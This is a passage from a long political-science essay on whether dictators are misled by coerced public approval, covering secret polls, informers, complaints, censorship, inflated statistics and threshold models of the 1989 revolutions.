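Everyone in the model, including the ruler, knows q. The ruler of the harshest regime cannot tell whether he is popular, but he knows that he cannot tell and prepares for the worst. He is uninformed but not deceived. A ruler is deceived if he underestimates q.

Suppose q is 0.9 but the ruler thinks it is 0.1. When he hears applause, he puts his chance of being popular at 81%, when it is really 32%. He assumes the opposition believes the same, so he leaves his forces in barracks. The opposition knows the true chance and challenges him, and he loses 68% of the time. A ruler in the same position who knew the true q would have given up 0.1 to deploy his forces and kept power. The third step in the argument, that the monitor does not correct its record, applies only to the deceived ruler.

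Gehlbach and colleagues call Ceauşescu "apparently oblivious of his unpopularity", which implies that he was deceived. But they also present him as a ruler whose gamble failed, and the ruler in their model knows the odds when he gambles. The rally gives some support to the first reading, because gathering 100,000 people for a televised speech during an uprising would have been reckless if he suspected that most of the country hated him.

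But he may never have counted on their affection. For decades his regime had told people when to clap, and they had clapped. He could have known that many of them disliked him and been wrong only in expecting them to obey once more.

The crowd's behaviour is also hard to interpret. The Archive of the Romanian Revolution of December 1989 (2009) gives rival accounts of how the commotion began. In one, a few people shouted and the rest took fright, so the noise on the broadcast came from people trying to get out of the square. In another, somebody set off firecrackers and demonstrators used the confusion to shout Ceauşescu down. The decision to hold the rally is also in dispute. Officers of the Securitate, his secret police, later said that party functionaries had thought of it, according to the same source, which doubts their motives. If the officers were telling the truth, the rally is weaker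 evidence of what Ceauşescu believed, although he still walked out onto the balcony.

Poland's Communists made a different kind of mistake that same year when they agreed to the first semi-free elections in the Soviet bloc (Kaminski, 1999, *How communism could have been saved*). Solidarity, the opposition movement, won every seat it could contest in the lower house and 99 of the 100 seats in the Senate. Neither side expected this result, according to the Center for History and New Media's *Solidarity Comes to Power*. Public Seminar's *The People's Vote That Ended Communism* adds that Solidarity's leaders had hoped for only piecemeal victories. Solidarity's leaders had no reason to be misled by applause for the party, so their mistake suggests that the country's real opinions were hard for anyone to see. The party's leaders also often ignored their experts, according to Routledge's summary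 of a book based on interviews with Jaruzelski and others.

The story of Nero, apparently the clearest case of deception, comes from Suetonius, a biographer who was born around the time of Nero's death and enjoyed making emperors look ridiculous. People also remember stories like these, while a ruler who distrusted the applause, kept his police ready and died a natural death left no such scene behind. Many rulers have paid for informers and secret polls, which would make little sense if they trusted public approval. Some rulers have probably been deceived, but more were likely just uninformed, and the best-known cases don't establish that false applause misled anyone.

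### Applause that nobody has to believe

The political scientist Lisa Wedeen raises a more basic objection, that a regime may demand praise without caring whether anyone means it. Hafiz al-Asad ruled Syria from 1970 to 2000, and its newspapers called him the "father" and the "gallant knight". Citizens held up placards that together formed his face, signed oaths in blood and put his picture in their shop windows. *Ambiguities after Asad* (Wedeen 2000) argues that this cult was meant to produce obedience rather than belief. Syrians had to behave "as if" they revered Asad.

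On this view, absurd praise is more useful to a regime than believable praise. People might call a leader competent because they think so, but if they will swear to something nobody could believe, the regime shows it can make them do almost anything. Each person also sees everyone else obeying and feels alone in not believing. Wedeen notes that imprisonment and torture declined in the 1990s, when the regime relied heavily on the leader's cult.

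Lisa Wedeen spent two and a half years in Syria and interviewed more than 100 people. *Acting "As If"* (1998) retells a story about a soldier she calls M, which she heard from a friend of his. A visiting officer ordered the soldiers of M's regiment to recount their dreams of the night before. One said he had climbed ladders of fire to kiss the leader's image in the sky. Another said he had seen the leader crush the sun in his hand and then light the earth with his face. M said he had dreamed that his mother was a prostitute in the officer's bedroom. The officer's men beat him, and the army discharged him.

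Presumably the officer didn't think anyone had really dreamed of ladders of fire. He learned which soldiers would play along, and his record of that was accurate. In the model's terms, q in the regiment was close to 1, so he couldn't tell from praise what the soldiers thought, but a refusal stood out at once. When Havel's greengrocer puts the slogan in his window, his superiors learn much the same thing, that he will play along.

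The objection weakens the third step, since a monitor that wants only obedience has nothing to correct. But that monitor still isn't safe, because people may obey only while they expect others to. A ruler can see who obeys today, but not how many would stop if their neighbours did. Wedeen describes Syrians learning from shared jokes and cartoons how common disbelief was, although she thinks the shared knowledge that everyone was complying unwillingly could also strengthen the cult. In 2000 she expected any short-run challenge to come from within the elite, and took the peaceful handover to Asad's son Bashar as a sign that the cult worked. Mass protests against Bashar's government broke out in 2011.

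Wedeen infers the purpose of the cult mostly from its effects. Asad may have enjoyed the flattery as much as Nero did, and a display meant to intimidate the public could still persuade the ruler that the public admires him.

### Does false approval lead to tighter control?

The fourth step in the argument is that a monitor acts on its inflated record of approval in ways that make more people hide their dissent. Experiments offer modest evidence that people say less when they feel more closely watched, but there is very little evidence that false approval leads a monitor to tighten control.

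In the model by Gehlbach and colleagues, applause never makes a ruler use more force. He calls out his forces when he hears jeers, or when he hears applause and doesn't believe it. If he believes it, he relaxes. Russia's recent history also fits poorly with the idea that high approval leads to more repression. The country became more repressive between 2015 and 2021, while the share of Russians who openly said they supported Putin fell from 88% to 63%. Many other things changed in those years, but high recorded approval can hardly have been the main cause of the increase in repression.

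A ruler who understands the problem also has a reason to stop before he silences everyone. *A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2022) considers a government that can block bad news but then never sees it, as happens when people censor themselves. If there is a 30% chance that things are going well, and citizens cooperate only when they think it at least 60% likely, the government does best to block 200 out of every 700 pieces of bad news, or about 29%. If it blocked more, citizens would no longer trust the absence of bad news, and the government would know less about when it needed force.

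Other researchers do find a vicious circle, but it runs through a ruler's advisers. In the model in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a ruler who has repressed opponents can expect worse treatment if he is overthrown, so he is more afraid of betrayal. An able adviser can tell when the ruler is vulnerable and may falsely assure him that he is safe, hoping to do well under the next government. A mediocre adviser can't judge the opposition's chances well enough to risk that, so he stays loyal. The frightened ruler picks the mediocre adviser, knowing he will get worse advice. Egorov and Sonin point out that Putin has given high government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards. The ruler in their model is uninformed rather than deceived, and public approval plays no part.

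Putkaradze (2023), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, has a ruler who really is deceived. Suppose the plan calls for 100 tonnes of grain, the harvest is 80, and frightened advisers report 95. The ruler sees a shortfall of 5 and corrects for that, when the real shortfall is 20. Nor can the advisers easily come clean later, because the true figure would look like a sudden collapse that they would have to explain. In equations, if v is the distance from the plan and e is the error in the reports,

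dv = α(−v + e)dt + σdW,

where α is how strongly the ruler responds to a shortfall he can see and σdW stands for random shocks such as bad weather. In the example v is −20 and e is −15, so he responds to 5. Control works for a few months to a year, and then things slowly get worse while the ruler believes he is doing reasonably well.

Putkaradze assumes for most of the paper that deception never decreases, so its growth is unsurprising. When he lets advisers become more honest while things are close to plan, the system is more stable. He fits the model to Soviet grain production from 1928 to 1940, but those years also included forced collectivisation and famine, so we cannot tell from the fit how much damage came from lying officials and how much from the policy.

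Of these models, the simulated authority that adjusts its rules by trial and error comes closest to the fourth step. It kept tightening its rules as open dissent fell, because punishing the few remaining dissenters took less effort. A real monitor could do the same without believing that the silent majority was on its side, and the record would still become less accurate.

Testing any of this on real governments is hard because they hide much of what they do. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* warns that counts of visible repression can give the wrong trend as well as the wrong total. If a government replaces 100 public arrests with 40 public arrests and 90 secret ones, the visible count falls by 60% while the true number rises by 30%. The paper proposes correcting for this by combining data on visible acts with surveys of what the public believes about opposition activists. In the most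 repressive countries, people would have good reason to be careful when answering those surveys too.

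## Secret polls, informers, complaints and officials' reports

A ruler who suspects that public approval is false can look for other evidence. *Dictatorship and Information* (2023), by the political scientist Martin Dimitrov, describes how communist regimes looked for it. He worked mainly from party, secret-police and news-agency archives that opened after 1989, and from similar material on China. In an interview with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2023), he said that by the 1980s Bulgaria's government knew in extraordinary detail how unpopular it was. If he is right, the third step in the argument fails for such rulers, because they did correct for false approval. How well a ruler can correct for it depends on how much fear distorts each source.

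### Polls for the Politburo

East Germany's ruling party, the SED, ran a secret polling institute from 1964 to 1979. It reported to the Politburo, the party's top committee, which also approved every questionnaire. Keeping the results secret stopped citizens from finding out how many others were unhappy, but it did not reassure the people answering the questions.

The historian Heinz Niemann tracked down 15 of the institute's documents. Costabile-Heming's (1994) review of his book *Meinungsforschung in der DDR* describes a survey taken shortly before the April 1968 vote on a new constitution. The survey found a clear majority in favour, and the vote confirmed it. Niemann saw no sign that anybody had pressed people to say yes. But voters in a one-party state had much the same reasons to be cautious as survey respondents, so the match may only mean that both measured the opinions people were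 willing to express.

As with the list experiments in Russia, changes over time are easier to interpret. The institute's figures rose and fell with the economy. A 1976 survey recorded a decline, but Erich Honecker, the party leader, presented the results as good news. When the party closed the institute in January 1979, he had its files shredded, according to Archivportal-D's *Institut für Meinungsforschung beim ZK der SED von 1965 bis 1975*.

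West Germany had its own way of finding out. From 1968 to 1989, the polling firm Infratest interviewed West Germans who had visited the East and asked what one particular person they had talked to there thought. The Easterners were chatting with relatives or friends, so they had less reason to hide their views than they would have had with a pollster. Gieseke (2015), in *Auf der Suche nach der schweigenden Mehrheit Ost*, publishes the results. Here is how the visitors said their contacts rated living conditions in East Germany:

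| Year | Good or very good | So-so | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 33% | 53% | 14% |
| 1978 | 26% | 57% | 16% |
| 1979 | 18% | 54% | 28% |
| 1988 | 20% | 53% | 27% |
| 1989 | 14% | 49% | 37% |

The sharp drop came in the year Honecker's institute closed. Gieseke warns against reading much into any single year, because the visitors may have heard what they expected to hear. The method also missed people without Western contacts, including many loyal officials who were not allowed any.

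### Informers and mood reports

Informers can listen to people who would never talk frankly to a pollster. But Dimitrov points out that citizens often suspect that someone is listening and may exaggerate their support.

In Leningrad in the 1930s, the secret police and party officials compiled *svodki*, or reports on the public mood. The police looked for hostile opinions. Party officials benefited from showing that people supported the regime, though they also had to prove that they were alert to enemies. Rimmel (1999), in *Svodki and popular opinion in Stalinist Leningrad*, found that the praise in the party's reports reads just like newspaper slogans, so nobody can tell who believed it and who was ambitious or afraid. The criticism is easier to believe, because the speakers risked a lot by voicing it. After the murder of the city's party leader, Sergei Kirov, in December 1934, for example,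 a cleaner at a sweet factory said that the women weeping for him just wanted to get promoted.

A ruler could learn from reports like these what people complained about, but not how many of them agreed. Officials nearly always described critical remarks as isolated, but a collective farmer reckoned that for every ten people who cried over Kirov, a hundred were glad. Rimmel doesn't think the reports are enough to determine how opinion was distributed. The reporting also made its own sources less reliable. Many reports mention people whom the police took away for questioning because of their views, and anyone who heard about that had a reason to be more careful next time.

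The people who write the reports can be afraid too. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, set up a reporting service after the uprising of June 1953 so that the leadership would hear of trouble in time. It reported daily at first, but only every two weeks by the end of 1955. In 1957 the party leader, Walter Ulbricht, complained that its reports on the public mood damaged the party and gave the enemy's agitation a legal outlet. The Stasi ended the service that year, and its minister didn't order regular reports on the public mood again until three years later. Daniela Münkel, who describes these events in her preface to *Die DDR im Blick der Stasi 1977* (Bispinck, 2012), adds that Stasi officers had to prove their loyalty to the party, which sometimes kept them from describing problems frankly. She finds their reports from the 1960s more authentic than those from the 1970s.

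Dimitrov argues that China had more secret-police informers than East Germany and still relies on them despite its cameras and social media monitoring. A camera can show who met whom, but someone who knows them has to report whether they were planning anything.

### Complaints and petitions

Dimitrov (2014), in *What the Party Wanted to Know*, argues that complaints were the main way communist leaders learned what people thought of how they were governed. He trusts complaints more than surveillance and considers them free from preference falsification, because someone who wants a flat or her unpaid wages has to say what is wrong. Bulgaria's leaders used complaints to find failing policies, trace corruption and judge how far people trusted the regime. Dimitrov drew on about 2,000 files found in a closet during repairs to the state archive in Sofia.

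Fear probably distorts a request for a flat less than it distorts praise for the party, but it still affects what people complain about. Someone with a leaking roof might ask for a new one and exaggerate the leak, but wouldn't ask for another party to vote for. Dimitrov accepts that complaints about strictly political matters could bring punishment, and Gieseke notes that East German petitioners became skilled at staying within what they were allowed to say.

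The number of complaints is also easy to misread. Suppose 10,000 households have a serious problem and 40% of them trust the authorities enough to write. The government gets 4,000 letters. A few years later, 15,000 households have a serious problem but only 20% write, so it gets 3,000. Problems have increased by half while complaints have fallen by a quarter, and an official who looked only at the letters would think life had improved.

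In Eastern Europe, complaints fell as the regimes approached collapse, though Dimitrov had expected to find that they rose. Officials at the time understood that the fall was a bad sign. In China, Xi Jinping's father, Xi Zhongxun, likewise said that more complaints meant more people trusted the party. Dimitrov concludes that complaints and protests are substitutes, because people who have given up on writing letters are more likely to protest. That would explain why China has many protests but the lowest rate of complaints among the communist countries he compared.

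Complaints and informers worked worst among ethnic minorities. Bulgaria and China recruited few informers from these groups and received few complaints from them. Both governments turned to repression and forced assimilation, which is unlikely to have made minorities more willing to talk.

### Criticism that censors leave alone

A ruler can also learn from what people publish, if he lets them publish it. Peter Lorentzen's *China's Strategic Censorship* (2014) models a government that wants journalists to expose corrupt local officials but fears that too many exposés will turn readers against the whole system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of a country's 100 counties have corrupt leaders, and that people will revolt if they read about more than 20 cases. The government does best to allow 20 stories and block the rest. If people are already angry about something else and would revolt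 after reading about more than 10, it allows only 10, so the press exposes less corruption when the public is angrier.

The government can still ask journalists to report the other cases only to officials. News agencies in communist countries did this, and Dimitrov counts them among the main collectors of information, alongside the party and the secret police.

Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found a similar pattern on Chinese social media. They published a study in 2013 and a follow-up in 2014, for which they wrote posts themselves and watched which ones disappeared. Both studies found that censors concentrated on posts that could help people act together, such as posts about protests, and left up much of the criticism of the government. If the system works this way, China's leaders can read many grievances online and lose sight mainly of plans to act on them.

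Talgatova describes several later studies which found that governments also censor criticism unrelated to organising. One of them, by Li Shao in 2018, found that Chinese censors tolerated some criticism of the government's performance but were stricter with posts that questioned the Communist Party's right to rule. The leadership can therefore learn from social media that people are angry about a hospital, but it is harder to learn whether they blame the party.

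Private companies also censor. Talgatova cites a study of Russian media firms, which disproportionately removed advertisements with anti-regime messages even without direct orders from the state. The government may never see a message that a company deletes out of caution, whereas a state censor has at least read what it deletes.

### Why a secret ballot is dangerous

A secret ballot solves the problem of fear better than any of these methods, because nobody can see a voter's choice and punish her for it. In a democracy, an election therefore corrects a government that has misread the public. But the public also learns from the result what other people think. In the earlier example of a thousand people, the ruler could learn from a secret poll that 600 disapproved. After an honest election, each of the 600 would also learn that she belonged to the majority.

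*Authoritarian Institutions* (Egorov and Sonin, 2024) lists gathering information among autocrats' reasons for holding elections, along with disciplining officials and projecting strength. Local elections are especially useful for gathering information because a bad result can reveal an unpopular mayor without putting the ruler's own position to a vote. But the mayor has good reason to make the result look better, and if local officials falsify the count to please their superiors, the ruler may end up as badly informed as the public.

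A ruler who publishes false election results must also hide the real ones, which is difficult when votes are counted in thousands of polling stations. In East Germany's local elections of 7 May 1989, the official list won almost 99% of the vote, according to the published results. Citizens watched the count at about 1,000 polling stations, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive of Stasi records, and could compare what they saw with the published figures. Civil rights groups proved election fraud for the first time, and people protested in many cities.

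The Stasi had known about the plan to observe the count. In December 1988, the department responsible for the opposition had warned against breaking the election law, because the regime's opponents would exploit any violation. The government had received good information and good advice but still published false results.

### Grain that did not exist

Officials are a watched population too. A county leader who reports a bad harvest may lose his job, so his superiors can be as badly misled about harvests as about public opinion.

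The worst example is China's Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to transform the economy rapidly. In 1958, local leaders competed to report record harvests, and the government announced that the country had produced 375 million tonnes of grain. Later official statistics put the figure at about 200 million. The state took grain from the countryside to feed the cities and export. Suppose the state demanded a quarter of each reported harvest. A commune that grew 100 tonnes but reported 190 would have to hand over 47.5 tonnes instead of 25, leaving its members with 52.5 tonnes instead of 75.

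In the summer of 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in a letter to Mao, who had him dismissed. The harvest that year was smaller than the year before, but the state collected more grain. Tens of millions of people died in the famine, though estimates vary widely.

False reports were only one cause of the famine. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine*, found that rural death rates were higher in regions that produced more food per person. They attribute this to a procurement system that took a larger share from productive regions and could not adjust when the harvest fell short of what planners expected. Such a system could take too much grain even from a commune that reported its harvest honestly.

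### Comparing growth with lights at night

Economic statistics are among the few official reports that can be checked against something officials don't control. People use more light at night as they grow richer, and satellites can measure that light. Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, developed a way to use it to improve growth figures for countries with poor statistics. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used it to look for exaggeration in reported growth.

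In simplified form, his comparison is

reported growth = (a + bA) × growth in lights,

where A is 0 for a democracy and 1 for an autocracy. The number a is the amount of growth that a democracy reports for each 1% increase in light, and b is the extra growth that an autocracy reports for the same increase. If a were 0.3 and b were 0.105, a 10% increase in light would go with reported growth of 3% in a democracy and about 4% in an autocracy.

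Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so an autocracy whose economy grew by 4% would report 5.4%. If this happened every year for 20 years, the economy would look about 31% larger than it was.

Martinez found that economic structure, urbanisation, access to electricity and the quality of statistical offices could not explain the gap, after checking whether growth might simply produce less light in autocracies, for example because they have different industries. In an earlier draft, Martinez (2018) also reported that the gap is larger in years of low growth, before elections and after a country loses eligibility for foreign aid, when governments have more reason to exaggerate.

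The best evidence that the exaggeration is deliberate comes from the components of GDP. In the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, Martinez explains that the exaggeration is concentrated in public investment and government consumption, and does not show up in areas such as foreign trade, where other countries have their own records. Honest mistakes would also appear in the figures that outsiders can check.

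Democratic governments also overstate growth, and Chan and colleagues found that a 1% overstatement was followed by a rise of about 0.5% in voters' support for the government.

Night lights don't show who is exaggerating a country's GDP. A ruler may believe figures inflated by provincial officials, but he presumably knows better if he ordered the exaggeration himself to impress investors. Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* mentions that China's premier Li Keqiang allegedly admitted that the country's GDP figures were unreliable. He was still running a province at the time, and according to press accounts of the conversation, he said he looked at electricity use, rail freight and bank lending instead. Stalin's government, by contrast, had the officials in charge of the 1937 census executed because their findings were unsatisfactory,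 which gave their successors a strong reason to report figures the government would like.

### When a second source helps

A second source can correct the record if the people behind it have nothing to gain by pleasing the ruler. Foreign customs officers, for example, don't care whether a dictator likes their trade figures. A tenant with a leaking roof cares what the authorities think of her, but she has to report the leak to get it repaired.

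A second source is much less useful if its reports come from the same frightened citizens or pass through officials whose careers depend on good news. Suppose fear raises measured approval by 20 points in a public survey, a secret survey and an election. The three results will agree, which might make a ruler more confident in them, but their average will still be 20 points too high.

Comparing sources with different biases works better than relying on one. If the party reports that almost everyone is content while complaints are falling and protests are increasing, something is wrong with the party's reports. But the comparison only helps a ruler who wants to know, and Honecker and Ulbricht both disliked what some of their sources found.

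### Leaders who knew and still fell

Dimitrov argues that a lack of information did not bring down the communist regimes of Eastern Europe in 1989. Bulgaria's leader, Todor Zhivkov, knew about popular discontent and even about the plot against him, according to Matovski's (2024) review of Dimitrov's book. But with the economy in trouble, the government couldn't afford to buy off unhappy citizens. People had also lost much of their fear. Arresting a few critics would no longer have been enough, and the regime lacked the means to repress everyone.

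East Germany offers some support for this. In the late 1980s, the regime's own pollsters and security services noticed that people were criticising it more often and more sharply, and Gieseke finds that they tracked this far more accurately than Infratest did. This was partly because people had begun to say in meetings, or to their bosses, what they had previously said only at home. So the regime's information improved as fear declined, when the regime was already losing control. According to a collection of Stasi reports published by the Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archive, the Stasi reported on 11 September 1989 that party members could "hardly" be told apart from non-members.

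Archival records can prove that a report reached a leader's desk, but rarely that he believed it. A leader may also know that support is falling without knowing how much is left. Poland's Communists did not expect their crushing election defeat in June 1989, so Dimitrov's claim that the regimes foresaw what was coming seems too strong, at least for Poland.

Dimitrov's findings may also not apply to other kinds of dictatorship. He studied single-party communist regimes, which lasted longer than other dictatorships and had decades to build up their sources. Egorov and Sonin write that dictators end up in an informational vacuum almost as a rule.

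Accurate information can even hasten a ruler's fall, because other people read it too. The men who removed Zhivkov dared to do so only after seeing security reports on growing discontent, Matovski writes. In East Germany, Stasi minister Erich Mielke gave Honecker's rival Egon Krenz a report on the worsening public mood, according to the Stasi-Mediathek. The next day, 17 October 1989, the Politburo forced Honecker out.

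## Why hidden dissent can surface suddenly

On 9 October 1989, eight days before the Politburo forced Honecker out, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. Half a million East Germans had risen against the regime in June 1953 and lost. Lohmann (1997) writes in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* that mass demonstrations were unheard of in the years between. What people told Western visitors suggests that discontent had been growing slowly, but the crowds appeared within weeks. Threshold models offer an explanation of how a gradual change in opinion can lead to a sudden change in behaviour.

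### Thresholds

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed that each member of a crowd has a threshold, which is how many others must act before she will. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, retell his example of 100 people in a square. One person will riot alone, another needs 1 other person to riot first, another needs 2, and so on up to 99. The person who needs nobody smashes a window, the person who needs 1 joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone who needs 2 replaces the person who needs 1, the first person still smashes the window but nobody joins in. A newspaper would report a mob in the first case and a lone vandal in the second, although the two crowds differ by only one person.

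Kuran used thresholds to explain revolutions. In his model, a person's threshold depends on how much she dislikes the government and on how other people will treat her if she says so. Take the woman from the earlier illustration, whose private position is 0.8. If S is the share of people who openly back the opposition, she gets (1 − S) + 0.2 from backing the government and S + 0.8 from opposing it. She changes sides when

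S + 0.8 > (1 − S) + 0.2,

which means when S is above 0.2. Her threshold is therefore 20%. With the same invented rewards, anyone's threshold is 1 minus her private position, so a mild critic at 0.6 waits until 40% of people are dissenting.

Kuran's best-known example compares two countries of ten people each, Northland and Southland, which differ only in the threshold of one cautious citizen. In each country, a small event, such as an insult from an official, lowers one person's threshold from 20% to 10%.

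| Country | Thresholds of the ten people (%) | Open dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Northland, before | 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10% |
| Northland, after | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 90% |
| Southland, before | 0, 20, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10% |
| Southland, after | 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 20% |

Before the insult, one person in each country dissents, and dissent stays at 10% because nobody else will join at that level. Afterwards, the insulted Northlander joins and brings dissent to 20%. The next person then joins and brings it to 30%, and so on until only the person with a threshold of 100% still backs the government. In Southland the insulted citizen joins too, but the next person needs 30%, so dissent stops at 20%.

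Neither government could have foreseen whether its country would erupt, even with an honest secret poll. If thresholds follow the formula above, five people in each country prefer the opposition, four prefer the government and one is exactly in the middle, so the poll would have given the same results in both countries.

The uprising also overstates support for the opposition. Nine Northlanders end up in the streets, but only five of them wanted the opposition to win. Three of the other four prefer the government and have joined because opposing it has become the safer choice. A new regime that judged its support by the size of the crowd would overestimate it, as the old regime overestimated its own.

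### Why discontent is not enough

Kuran measures how explosive a quiet country is by taking the change in open dissent that a push would cause and subtracting the size of the push needed. Suppose nobody dissents openly in either of two countries. In the first, dissent takes off only once people believe that half the population backs the opposition, and it then settles at 80%, so the score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. In the second, dissent takes off once people believe that 20% back the opposition, and it then spreads to everyone, so the score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

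Growing discontent can raise this score without triggering open dissent. In one of Kuran's examples, a fifth of the population comes to want the opposition's full programme, but nobody speaks out because doing so alone is too risky. He quotes a Russian revolutionary journal's remark that "No village has ever revolted merely because it was hungry". He also cites a study of France between 1830 and 1960 in which Snyder and Tilly found no correlation between discontent and collective violence.

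This can mislead a monitor that watches living standards for signs of trouble. If hardship rose for ten years without protest, the monitor might conclude that people had got used to it.

### Leipzig, autumn 1989

In the summer of 1989, unhappy East Germans could try to leave, and tens of thousands did once Hungary opened its border with Austria that September. Meanwhile, the small opposition groups at home had begun to organise openly. New Forum, Democracy Now and several others published founding appeals within weeks of one another. People who had wondered only whether to leave could now also stay and get involved, though most did neither and waited.

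The Leipzig demonstrations took place on thirteen consecutive Mondays, from 25 September to 18 December 1989. The first drew only a few thousand people. On 9 October the authorities had police, soldiers and factory militias ready, and many marchers feared a massacre like the one in Beijing four months earlier, but nobody fired. The crowds kept growing after that, and more than 300,000 people came on 6 November. The Berlin Wall opened three days later, and East Germany ceased to exist on 3 October 1990.

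Susanne Lohmann, a political scientist, explained in a 1994 article how protest marches can work as signals. Each East German knew from experience a little about how bad the regime was, and the turnout let people pool what they knew. The signal depends on who marches as well as how many. Suppose a town has 50 known dissidents who will march whatever happens. If 50 people turn out, bystanders learn nothing. If 500 turn out, at least 450 are people who usually keep quiet, and a bystander may conclude that things are worse than she thought.

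Lohmann's account differs from Kuran's, in which people already know what they want and are waiting until it is safer to say so. If Lohmann is right, some of those who marched in November had not been hiding much in August, and changed their minds about the regime after seeing who else was against it.

The marchers in Leipzig also had examples from abroad. The Nation's *History Didn’t Bring Down the Berlin Wall—Activists Did* points to the marches in Hungary that spring and to Solidarity's election victory in Poland. Each success made the next seem more possible. Just over a week after the Wall opened, students in Prague began the demonstrations that brought down one-party rule in Czechoslovakia.

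### Who saw it coming

Four months after the Berlin Wall opened, the Allensbach Institute, a polling firm, asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Kuran reports that 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise. Another 18% said they had expected it, but not so soon, and only 5% said yes without qualification. People usually overestimate in hindsight how well they predicted events, so the surprise was probably even more widespread.

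West Germans could speak freely about the East, but many were unsure what would happen there. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)*, 23% of them expected in 1989 that the division of Germany would end in the foreseeable future, up from 7% in 1983, and 44% were unsure. Reforms in Poland and the Soviet Union had raised their hopes, so at least some outsiders saw that change was possible.

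Even the leader of the Iranian revolution doubted it would succeed. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini told the public that the monarchy was about to collapse, but he told close associates that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. That December, his lieutenants were still looking for a country that would take him after his French visa expired in April. The Shah left Iran the next month. Empress Farah had asked in May 1978, "who is this Khomeini?", and the Soviet Union supported the Shah until the last few weeks.

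Kuran takes these stories, along with similar ones from France in 1789 and Russia in 1917, as evidence that people had hidden their opinions from everyone, including one another. Khomeini's misjudgement supports this better than the Shah's does. Iranians had good reason to flatter the Shah, but few needed to deceive Khomeini, who was in exile, about how much they hated the Shah, and he still couldn't tell how many would act on that hatred.

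### Did the protesters think they mattered?

In Kuran's model, people ignore their own influence on the outcome. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp disagrees. He and two colleagues surveyed 1,300 residents of Leipzig in late 1990, along with 209 members of opposition groups. A large share said they had believed taking part in the protests would make a difference. Opp concludes that protesters overestimated their chances of bringing about change, and that this helps explain why they took the risk.

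Lohmann objects that people can act on accurate beliefs about their influence and still rebel. Her example has ten people, at least three of whom must revolt to bring down the regime. Success is worth 1 to each of them, and each has a private cost of joining somewhere between 0 and 1. A person's action matters only if exactly two of the other nine join. If each of them joins with probability C, the chance of that is

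36 × C² × (1 − C)⁷.

She joins if her cost is below this chance. Everyone's expectations are correct only if the chance also equals C, which happens when C is 0, 0.036 or 0.282. At 0, nobody joins because nobody expects anyone else to. At 0.036 the revolt succeeds less than 1% of the time, and at 0.282 it succeeds about 57% of the time. The same ten people, wanting the same things, could all stay passive or mount a revolt that is more likely than not to succeed.

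Lohmann also distrusts the survey. The researchers asked their questions after everybody knew that the protests had succeeded, and people might have remembered feeling less confident if the police had opened fire. Opp replies that we learn much more about what protesters thought from surveys than from a formal model with unrealistic assumptions and no data.

Lohmann's criticism of the survey is convincing, but her model doesn't settle the matter either. She accepts that huge crowds challenge theories of this kind, because one person in them has almost no chance of tipping the balance. Some people in Leipzig probably did overrate their influence, while others joined because they were angry or because marching had become safe. Kuran and Lohmann agree, importantly for a monitor, that what people do depends on what they expect others to do, and that these expectations can change overnight while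 opinions stay the same.

### Groups that kept a norm nobody liked

Nobody can check what Leipzigers privately wanted in August 1989, but in a laboratory, researchers can give people preferences by paying them for one choice rather than another, then watch whether they act on those preferences.

In *Living a Lie*, Duffy and Lafky (2018) put 288 students into 24 groups of 12. In every round, each student chose X or Y in view of the group. At first everyone preferred X, but from round 2 onwards members switched one by one to preferring Y, until all 12 did. Students who chose what they preferred earned $9 times the share of the group that made the same choice, while those who chose against their preference earned either $3 or $6.43 times that share, depending on their group. The $6.43 groups were under strong pressure to conform, because students could still earn quite well by going along with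 the majority against their own preference.

Suppose five of the 12 people in a group under strong pressure prefer Y. If all five choose it, each earns 9 × 5/12 = $3.75. If one of them switches to the majority's choice, that person earns 6.43 × 8/12 = $4.29, so hiding the preference pays more. If six prefer Y and all choose it, each earns $4.50, while switching would pay only $3.75. Under weak pressure, honesty already pays more when four people prefer Y.

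Most groups behaved roughly as predicted. Under strong pressure the change started later, but once a quarter of the group was choosing Y, the rest followed within one or two rounds on average. Under weak pressure this took four or more rounds. These results are some of the best evidence for the fifth step in the argument, because the researchers knew everyone's real preference and could see that more hiding was followed by a faster change.

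Two of the 24 groups, both under strong pressure, never changed. All their members had come to prefer Y, and each could have earned $9 a round instead of $6.43 if they had switched together, but almost all of them kept choosing X until the end. The same thing happened when these groups played a second time.

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, found many more groups that got stuck. They ran 54 small societies, most with 20 members, whose members met in random pairs and chose blue or green. Everyone began by preferring blue and gradually came to prefer green. Two people who chose different colours both paid a penalty, which was heaviest for those who moved first. The researchers could calculate the share of green choices at which following the crowd would start to pay:

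tipping point = 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p,

where b is the benefit of choosing one's preferred colour and p is the largest possible penalty. If b is 14% of p, the tipping point is 43%.

| What the researchers changed | Tipping point | Societies that switched to green, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 43% | 0 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 |
| Members set the penalty themselves | About 40% | 1 |
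| Members voted in a poll on which colour they preferred | 43% | 5 |
| Members learned what people in other societies preferred | 43% | 4 |
| Fewer members | 43% | 3 |
| Reward for those who switched first | 43% | 3 |
| Faster news of others' choices | 43% | 1 |

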